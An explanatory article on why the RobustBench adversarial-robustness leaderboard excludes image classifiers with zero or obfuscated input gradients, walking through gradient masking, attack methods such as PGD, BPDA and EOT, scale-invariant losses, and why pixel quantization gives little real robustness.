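# Why adversarial-robustness benchmarks exclude defenses with zero or obfuscated input gradients

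## What a robustness benchmark measures and which models it refuses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In images, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. A person might still see a horse while the classifier outputs "deer". Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate neural networks have this weakness. They have published many defenses, but many of these turned out to be much weaker than reported. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with one fixed set of attacks. They measured lower robustness than the papers had reported in nearly every case, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

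The natural remedy is a benchmark that runs the same attacks on every model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main public one for image classifiers, a leaderboard of the same name. Because of what it measures and how its attacks work, the leaderboard excludes, among other models, classifiers whose input gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the input) is zero almost everywhere.

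### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Write x for an image, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. An attacker may add a perturbation δ from some allowed set Δ. The threat model is the statement of what the attacker knows and how large Δ is. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model; a black-box attacker can only query its outputs. Two kinds of limit dominate the literature:

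- Under the ℓ∞ limit, max |δⱼ| ≤ ε. Every pixel value may move, but none by more than ε.
- Under the ℓ2 limit, √(Σ δⱼ²) ≤ ε. The total length of the change has a cap, and the attacker decides how to spend it.

For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Croce and colleagues set ε to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Image files store brightness in integer steps from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker move every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole change. Within it, an attacker can move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values in the image by about 2.3 steps each.

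Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier f gets right under every allowed change:

R(f) = share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for all δ in Δ

The words "for all" make this a worst-case measure, so an image counts as a failure if even one δ causes a misclassification. A normally trained network on the RobustBench table classifies 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

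The definition assumes that y remains the right label throughout Δ. Croce and colleagues chose limits from the literature for which this should hold, but it does not always hold. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. A human would therefore score around 90%, and a model that scored higher would be agreeing with labels that people reject.

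### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute R(f) exactly for a network of useful size. Even if attackers could change brightness only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 values would have 17 settings from −8 to +8, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around a single original. Cleverer methods use the fact that a network of on-off units is linear within each pattern of active units. Checking one pattern is easy, but the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves all its cases efficiently.

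R(f) can still be bounded from both sides. An attack searches Δ for a change that causes a misclassification. If it finds one, anyone can verify the result by running the classifier on the altered image and checking the label and the size of the change. If it finds none, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the outcome doesn't show which. The share of images on which the attack fails is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for particular images that no δ in Δ changes the prediction.

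The two bounds on robust accuracy can be close. For one small five-layer network on the leaderboard, the proved lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound found by attack is 32.64%, a difference of 40 images in a test set of 10,000. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most models, especially those not trained for certification, the provable bound is far below the true robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues rank models by upper bounds alone.

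Ranking models by upper bounds on their robust accuracy can put a less robust model first. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A has adversarial examples for 400 of them, and the attack finds 390, so the benchmark reports a robust accuracy of 61% when the true figure is 60%. Model B has adversarial examples for 700, but something in its design hampers the attack, which finds only 250. The benchmark reports 75% when the true figure is 30%, and so ranks Model B above Model A even though B is half as robust.

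The reported robust accuracy equals the true robust accuracy plus the share of images on which the attack missed an existing adversarial example. An attack that missed the same share on every model would raise all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking becomes unreliable when the misses are concentrated in particular designs.

### How the attacks search

The basic search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and it changes the image so as to raise L. For the ℓ∞ limit one step reads

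δ_new = clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε )

and an attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random δ inside the limit.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the loss.
3. Propagate backwards through the network to obtain ∇L, which has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening this value raises the loss.
4. Move every value by the step size α in the direction of its entry's sign.
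5. Clip each change back to between −ε and +ε, and each pixel to its valid range.
6. Repeat from the second step, and at the end check whether the label has changed.

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ limit caps each entry of the step separately. Near the current point, a step s changes the loss by about Σ gⱼsⱼ, where g is the gradient. If no entry of s may exceed α in magnitude, this sum is largest when each sⱼ equals α times the sign of gⱼ. Under the ℓ2 limit, the attacker instead steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. With α = 2/255, which Bartoldson and colleagues use in training, a pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction each time reaches the ε = 8/255 boundary in four steps.

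PGD has settings that a careless or optimistic evaluator can get wrong, above all the step size. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same procedure on the "difference of logits ratio", a loss that compares the correct class's score with its rivals' and does not depend on the overall scale of the scores.
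- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with the help of gradients.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail on it. Three of the four depend on the input gradient.

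### The three restrictions

Croce and colleagues admit a classifier to RobustBench only if it has "in general non-zero gradients" with respect to its inputs. Its forward pass, the computation from image to label, must also be fully deterministic and contain no optimization loop.

The benchmark bans randomness partly because "correct under every allowed change" no longer has a single meaning if a model's answer for the same image varies from run to run. Randomness also adds noise to every estimate of the gradient, and the usual countermeasure, averaging over the random choices, is not always enough. The difficulty with optimization loops is more practical. Some defenses solve a small optimization problem for every image before classifying it, and propagating gradients back through that process is very hard or takes an enormous amount of computation.

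The condition on gradients is the loosest in its wording. "In general" carries no number. It plainly excludes a classifier that first rounds every pixel to a few levels, which makes the output constant under tiny changes of the input and the gradient zero almost everywhere. It leaves open how much of the input space may have a zero or misleading gradient before a model becomes inadmissible. The case for this condition has four premises:

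1. Zero gradients make gradient-based attacks ineffective.
2. No known defense that relies solely on zero gradients over large parts of the input space achieves competitive robustness.
3. Zeroth-order attacks, which use only output values and would have to take over, do not perform as well as gradient-based ones.
4. Evaluators can attack such a model with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forward and puts a smooth stand-in for the non-differentiable part into the gradient computation, but this method "can hardly be standardized".

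From these Croce and colleagues conclude that the benchmark should leave such models out until a reliable standard evaluation for them exists.

Gradient attacks such as PGD fail when every entry of ∇L is zero. The sign of each entry is then zero too, so the update adds nothing and the attack ends at the random point where it began. Croce and Hein demonstrated a milder version of this with a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. PGD barely worked on it until they divided the model's output scores by a constant. This changed neither the model's decisions nor its vulnerability, but PGD then gave a lower and far more accurate estimate of its robustness.

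This failure alone would justify only a change of attack. AutoAttack already includes Square Attack, but gradient-free attacks are weaker than PGD, so a zero-gradient model ranked on its Square Attack result would face a weaker test than its competitors, as Model B did. BPDA would make gradient attacks usable again, but Croce and colleagues know of no standard procedure that performs well across the excluded kinds of defense. Someone would have to build an attack for each defense by hand, which takes time and makes the result depend on that person's skill.

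The claim that no such defense is competitive implies that little of value is lost by refusing to measure these defenses, but it has no bearing on whether the measurement is reliable. It is also the easiest of the four premises to refute, since Croce and colleagues say only that they were not aware of a competitive one, and a single good counterexample would overturn the claim.

The benchmark's maintainers openly value reliable evaluation over accepting all defenses "with the risk that the robustness is drastically overestimated". They concede that this may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift the restrictions once reliable standardized methods appear.

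### The rule and the leaderboard in 2026

As of May 2026, Croce and colleagues still list all three conditions, in essentially the original terms, in the description of the project's software package. They add that defenses that violate these conditions often "only make gradient-based attacks harder", except for those with concrete provable guarantees. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense, against models already on the leaderboard. RobustBench publishes the results in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy and ranks models by that column.

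In April 2026, the largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained on adversarial examples that PGD generated from 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 paper, also lists it first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on this table as of July, none published after 2024.

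The entry in second place shows that a reversal like that of the invented models can happen among admitted models too. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took finished models from the leaderboard and inserted an extra operation before each activation function. Whenever an internal feature lies close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average; otherwise the feature passes through unchanged. Within the flattened zone the gradient that flows back is zero, which is why Amini and colleagues added the operation only after training. AutoAttack then gave a new record of 75.28%. A later evaluation with BPDA brought the figure down to 73.10%, below the same network without the operation. The pattern repeats on a second network:

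| Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

All of these numbers are upper bounds, so the true order could still differ. But the operation appears to add one to one and a half points under AutoAttack alone, and that gain disappears on both networks under the stronger attack. Bunzel ranked the models by their AutoAttack accuracy and so still named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model in July 2026, at 75.28%.

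## How an input gradient becomes zero or useless

MeanSparse removes the input gradient only in narrow zones. Other designs remove it almost everywhere, or leave one that points attacks in the wrong direction. Some but not all of these problems have a standard remedy. RobustBench's rule mentions only zero gradients.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the name gradient masking to defenses that produce a model without "useful gradients". Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output stays constant until a different training image becomes the most similar, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the image. Attackers can still compute adversarial examples on a smoothed version of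 the classifier, and these often fool the original.

Papernot and colleagues got around masking by training a substitute network on labels queried from the target, then using the substitute's gradients to attack the target. One target had been trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, a one-step gradient attack fooled it on 10.12% of images when computed from its own gradients and on 38.54% when computed from the substitute's. The target was therefore vulnerable to adversarial examples that its own gradients did not lead to. For a target trained with ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so using the substitute made little difference.

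Later definitions also focus on whether the gradient is useful. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applies the term when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

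*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for the special case of gradient masking that follows necessarily from how a defense is built. A network can also learn misleading gradients during training, without any component that blocks them, and this counts as masking but not obfuscation. A benchmark maintainer can find a rounding layer by reading the code, but can detect learned masking only by attacking the model. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

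### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients, which correspond closely to RobustBench's three restrictions.

A defense has shattered gradients when a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability makes its gradients nonexistent or incorrect. Such operations include JPEG compression, rounding pixel values to fewer bits, and thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA to attack defenses with shattered gradients.

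Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time. One such defense randomly switches off units in the network; another resizes the image by a random amount and pads it at random. A gradient computed on one run belongs to that run's random choices, and the next run makes different ones. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages over the choices. If t is the random transformation, then

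∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it by drawing k transformations and averaging their gradients. Ten draws per step reduced the unit-switching defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The resizing defense's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to average over many more random choices. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that accuracy to 0.0%.

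Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs many rounds of computation before it classifies. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive rounds. If each round halves or doubles the gradient, fifty rounds shrink or grow it by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

An attacker can sometimes avoid these rounds by a change of variables. Suppose g is the purifying step and h is a differentiable function whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z by differentiating f(h(z)), without differentiating g. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which purifies an image by finding a close match among the outputs of a generative network. They found adversarial examples that a perfect purifier would have left unchanged, but the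 real purifier altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images, so Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defenses that they broke only partially.

### How rounding produces an exact zero

Goodfellow describes the simplest shattered gradient. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network g and place a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c,  f(x) = g(h(x))

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 4, every pixel value above 0.5 and up to 0.75 becomes 0.75. A pixel at 0.6 can move a little in either direction without changing the output, so the derivative there is zero. At 0.5 the output jumps from 0.5 to 0.75 and the derivative does not exist. The derivative is called "zero almost everywhere" because the jumps are isolated points, which a value drawn at random from the interval misses with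 probability one.

The function h treats each pixel separately, so the chain rule for pixel j is short. With u = h(x) for the rounded image,

∂L/∂xⱼ = h′(xⱼ) · ∂L/∂uⱼ

The first factor is zero for every pixel, so the product is zero too, even though the second factor can be large because g is as sensitive to its own input as it was before. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, however many iterations it runs and however large its step size. Restarting from another random point only tests that point. Landing exactly on a jump would not help either, because libraries such as PyTorch also return zero as the derivative of rounding there.

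With c = 255, h removes the gradient but does not protect the network against any adversarial example that an image file can store. Image files already record brightness in multiples of 1/255, and h leaves these values unchanged, so the networks f and g agree on every image that a file can store.

A function whose gradient is zero wherever it exists can still change its output at jumps. If the loss has no jumps, and the absolute values of its gradient's entries add up to at most G throughout the allowed region, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can raise the loss by at most ε·G. This bound doesn't apply to a staircase, which rises only at its jumps, where it has no derivative. Goodfellow devised the staircase example against CLEVER, a score that estimates from gradients at random points how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. CLEVER would find only zero gradients and treat f as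 constant.

CLEVER's theory covers only functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fifth of each step, the derivative is zero over four-fifths of the pixel range, and narrower ramps bring that fraction as close to one as the defender wants. RobustBench's requirement that gradients be non-zero "in general" does not specify whether such a model qualifies.

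### Small gradients and wrong gradients

A small gradient can also be a sign of real robustness. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of several CIFAR-10 networks along the direction of the gradient. In an undefended network, the loss climbs quickly and stays high. In a network trained on PGD examples, it climbs much more slowly because training has pushed the decision boundary further from the image. In networks with masked gradients, it rises sharply right next to the image and then falls again, so the gradient is large but points in a useless direction.

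Gomes trained one network on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step at ε = 16/255. Its accuracy was 77% under a single-step attack at ε = 8/255, higher than its 71% on unaltered images, but 0% under PGD with 25 steps. Accuracy fell much less under stronger attacks for a network trained on PGD examples at ε = 8/255, which scored 35% under the single-step attack, 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack.

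A small gradient at the image itself is weak evidence of robustness, because the bound ε·G is small only if gradients are small throughout the allowed region. Gomes also trained networks with a penalty on how strongly their outputs react to tiny input changes. With the heaviest penalty, the network's accuracy still fell from 63.5% on unaltered images to 10% under AutoAttack.

A gradient can also be wrong by design. The semi-discrete model in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* makes a hard, discontinuous choice on the forward pass but uses the gradient of a soft version of that choice on the backward pass. This gradient is non-zero but approximates the real model poorly. The paper describes this as obfuscation, and therefore reports the lowest accuracy over a suite of attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. A rule against zero gradients, read literally, would still admit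 this model because its gradient is non-zero.

Under the ℓ∞ limit, PGD works even with very small gradients because it uses only the sign of each entry. An entry of 10⁻¹⁶ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 10. But if the computer rounds the small entry to zero, PGD doesn't move the pixel.

### Gradients that vanish in floating-point arithmetic

A classifier's last layer produces one score, or logit, zᵢ for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

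pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),  CE = −log p_y

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ  (sum over the wrong classes i)

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to 0. In exact arithmetic, the gradient would be tiny but still have the right signs.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, gives an example in which the gradient's signs are lost. For one image, a network's two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3×10⁻⁴³, but this is below the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision (about 10⁻³⁸), and the computation returned exactly 0. The probabilities became 1 and 0, both coefficients became zero, and backpropagation produced a zero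 gradient at every pixel. For a similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, the wrong class had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient remained nonzero.

Nobody had tried to defend these networks. One of them, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, had a zero gradient at the first PGD step on all 1,000 bubble images tested. Its measured robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 100% even at ε = 255/255, which lets an attacker change every pixel to any value. The measured accuracy fell to 0% when the attack used a loss that avoids the softmax.

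Some defenses cause the same failure by making logits larger. Multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 leaves the decisions unchanged but shrinks the coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient exponentially. Defensive distillation, an early and well-known defense, has this effect. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that the method divides the logits by a "temperature" T greater than 1 during training, then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. The second network learns large logits to compensate for the division, and they stay large when the network runs without it.

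Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the softmax inputs back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack got 96.4% of handwritten digits misclassified as a class the attacker chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) confirms that the gradients of distilled networks were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero.

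### A loss that does not depend on scale

Dividing the logits by a constant works, but someone has to choose the constant for each model. Croce and Hein removed that choice with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in the ratio. For example, if the correct class has logit 10 and the wrong classes have logits 4 and 2, the DLR loss is −6/8 = −0.75. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, but the runner-up's softmax probability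 drops from about 0.0025 to about 10⁻²⁶¹, which the computer stores as zero.

The numerator alone is an older loss by Carlini and Wagner. It avoids most of the trouble because it contains no exponentials, though an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used this simpler loss because a two-class problem has no third-largest logit.

Croce and Hein's measurements on CIFAR-10, with ε at about 8/255, show how the choice of loss can affect an attack's success. The table gives the accuracy of four networks under each attack. The networks come from work by Madry, Atzmon, Pang and Xiao and their colleagues. For DLR, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack's version, which targets nine wrong classes in turn.

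| Network | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% |
| Pang, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

Atzmon's network is the one with the vanishing gradient on which Croce and Hein had tried dividing the logits. With the cross-entropy loss, the attack found almost no adversarial examples. With DLR, it cut the robustness estimate nearly in half without any adjustment for this network. Across all their deterministic models, APGD-DLR was always less than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, whereas APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind. The choice of loss still matters for new defenses. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a training method that masks parts of the input resisted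 standard gradient attacks but had near-zero accuracy under APGD-DLR.

Besides DLR, another standard repair is to keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two largest. They choose t to minimize rounding errors relative to the useful part of the gradient. Until the attack succeeds, the size of that part is proportional to (t/Δ)·(1 − p), where p is the rescaled probability of the top class. With two classes this equals t/(1 + eᵗ) divided by Δ, which is largest near t = 1.28 and practically zero at t = 100. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the rescaled loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy or DLR.

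No such repair exists for rounding of the input. Written out from the pixels to the loss, the gradient of a quantized model is a product:

∂L/∂xⱼ = h′(xⱼ) · Σᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂uⱼ) · (∂L/∂zᵢ)

Changing the loss changes only the last factor, ∂L/∂zᵢ. A saturated softmax makes that factor zero, so a better loss restores the gradient. A different loss doesn't help with rounding, which makes h′(xⱼ) zero, because the product is then zero for any finite values of the other factors. Higher numerical precision doesn't help either, because the derivative of the rounding function is zero even in exact arithmetic.

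Changing the loss can also fail when a network has discontinuities deeper inside it, even if the gradient is not zero. Xiao's network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever a different set of activations is kept. Switching to the DLR loss lowered the estimated robust accuracy from 39.99% to 32.34%, and FAB, AutoAttack's other gradient-based attack, found no adversarial examples. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gave an estimate of 20.44%. When Croce and Hein doubled its query limit and ran it from ten random starts on 500 images, accuracy fell to 8.0%.

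## Why quantizing the input does not make a classifier robust

Rounding pixel values makes the input gradient zero, but when those values are evenly spread, it gives no real protection on average. Most slightly altered pixels round back to the level they had before, but the others change by more than the attacker moved them, and the two effects cancel.

### The average harmful change stays the same

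Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied the usual rule for rounding a pixel value x between 0 and 1 to k levels:

T(x) = floor( (k − 1)·x + 0.5 ) / (k − 1)

With k = 8, the levels are 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1. The step between them is s = 1/7, or about 36.4/255, and a threshold lies halfway between each pair of neighbouring levels. The attacker has the usual limit of ε = 8/255.

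On the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel at 40 rounds to 36.4. If the attacker raises it to 48, it still rounds to 36.4, so the change has no effect. A pixel at 50 also rounds to 36.4, but raising it to 58 takes it over the threshold at 54.6. It then rounds to 72.9, so a change of 8 in the pixel changes the rounded value by 36.4.

The attacker can push a pixel over a threshold in the harmful direction only if the pixel starts within 8/255 of that threshold. There are seven thresholds, so for uniformly distributed values the probability is 7 × 8/255, or about 22%. Crossing a threshold changes the pixel by one step, 36.4/255, so the mean harmful change is 8/255, the same as without rounding. In general, for an attack budget ε and step size s, the probability is ε/s and the change is s, so the mean is ε, including when rounding to 4 or 16 levels.

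For a linear classifier, this result carries over to the decision. Let the margin be m = Σ wⱼuⱼ + b, where u is the image that reaches the classifier and a positive m means a correct label. Without rounding, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight and the margin falls by ε·Σ|wⱼ|. (This ignores pixels so close to black or white that the valid range cuts the push short.) With rounding, value j lowers the margin by s·|wⱼ| with probability ε/s, so the expected loss of margin is

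Σ |wⱼ| · s · (ε/s) = ε · Σ |wⱼ|

The same perturbation is optimal against the classifier with and without rounding, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the thresholds are. PGD can't find this perturbation on the rounded classifier because every gradient entry is zero, but a single gradient step on the unrounded classifier gives it exactly.

The calculation assumes that pixel values are spread evenly between thresholds and that the size and sign of a weight are unrelated to how close its pixel is to a threshold. It does not assume that pixels are independent, because dependence affects only how much the lost margin varies between images. If pixels were independent and all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier had the same size, about 675 values would cross a threshold in the harmful direction, and the standard deviation of the lost margin would be 3.4% of its mean. The true variation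 is larger because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other.

For a deep network this is only a guide, because the output depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their weighted sum. Rounding turns a change of 8/255 in every value into a change of 36.4/255 in about a fifth of the values, which makes the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation 2.1 times as large. A given network may be more or less robust to this sparser perturbation than to the original.

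Rounding also distorts unattacked images. Rounding to eight levels changes a uniformly distributed value by 9.1/255 on average, which is more than the attacker is allowed to change it. When Chen and colleagues applied this rounding to the inputs of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 95.01% to 83.66%.

### Where rounding helps and where it hurts

The assumption of evenly spread values fails badly on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Attacks on MNIST commonly change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, so if the defender rounds pixels to 0 or 1 with a threshold at 0.5, only that 6% can cross it. If the harmful direction is up as often as down, the mean harmful change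 is about 0.03 with rounding and at least 0.15 without it, since every unrounded pixel can move by the full 0.3 in at least one direction.

Experiments confirm the benefit. Chen and colleagues attacked a normally trained MNIST network, using BPDA on the rounded version. Rounding to two levels raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 75.39%. For a network trained on adversarial examples, rounding raised it from 92.72% to 97.32%. They also certified robustness on MNIST by proving, for given images, that no allowed change alters the prediction, so that result doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. If no allowed change moves a pixel across a threshold, the rounded image and its predicted label stay the same.

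Other papers report similar results on MNIST. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that a standard network with binarized inputs was about as robust as the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) criticizes the leading MNIST defense for performing "not much better than simple input binarization". In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at ε = 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. The paper's explanation is that thresholding helps mainly when the data are already close to binary.

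The protection is crude, however. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examined a thresholded MNIST model that tolerates any change of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Changes within that limit can make people read a digit as a different one, but both versions are identical after rounding, so the model confidently gives them the same label.

Rounding enlarges a perturbation when many pixel values lie near the rounding thresholds. If every pixel were just below a threshold, adding 8/255 to each would change its rounded value by 36.4/255, over four times as much. Rounding can also erase the difference between classes. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images whose values are near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both into 1.

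Pixel values in colour photographs don't cluster the way they do in MNIST. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 networks with rounding added after training. They attacked the rounded models with BPDA and the unrounded ones with ordinary PGD.

| Levels | Normal training, unaltered images | Normal training, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 |
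|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 87.20% | 47.20% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 74.59% | 34.30% |

At the benchmark's usual ε, rounding to eight levels appears to add 1.3 points to the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. Even this gain may not be real, because the attack on the rounded model used approximate gradients, while the attack on the unrounded model used exact ones.

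Networks that Chen and colleagues trained normally on rounded images gave the results least favourable to the linear calculation. At ε = 2/255, such a network scored 28.13% with eight levels and 46.44% with two, compared with 4.20% without rounding. These networks may have learned to tolerate pixels that jump by a whole level, or BPDA may have missed adversarial examples. The scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. The gain was also measured at a quarter of the benchmark's ε, and the two-level network lost almost 15 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

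Chen and colleagues also tried fitting the levels to the training data. They built a palette from its most frequent colours, keeping the chosen colours a minimum distance apart, and replaced each pixel with the nearest palette colour. With 300 colours, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.90% under attack, about the same as with plain rounding. With 50 colours, it fell to 39.50%.

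Chen and colleagues explain this by a conflict between robustness and accuracy. For robustness, the colours in the palette should be far apart, with few pixels near the boundaries between them, but accuracy also requires every pixel to be close to some colour in the palette. A palette can meet both requirements if the pixels form tight, well-separated clusters. In an idealized model of such images, they prove that rounding can protect against perturbations up to five times as large as the underlying network tolerates. In CIFAR-10, the pixels fill the space between clusters, so an accurate palette needs many colours close together, and small perturbations then move many pixels from one colour to another.

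### Thermometer encoding

The most prominent defense based on quantization replaced each pixel value with a string of l zeros and ones. Digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This encoding rounds the value and gives the network's first layer a separate weight for each level, so the layer's response to brightness can be nonlinear. The motivation was a theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too linearly.

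Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported that this encoding raised the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 50.00% to 79.16%. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on a network with discrete inputs, so they built an attack that searches over the encodings, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). Under LS-PGA, the encoding alone gave about 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, roughly 8/255. Training on adversarial examples from seven steps of LS-PGA raised accuracy to about 80%.

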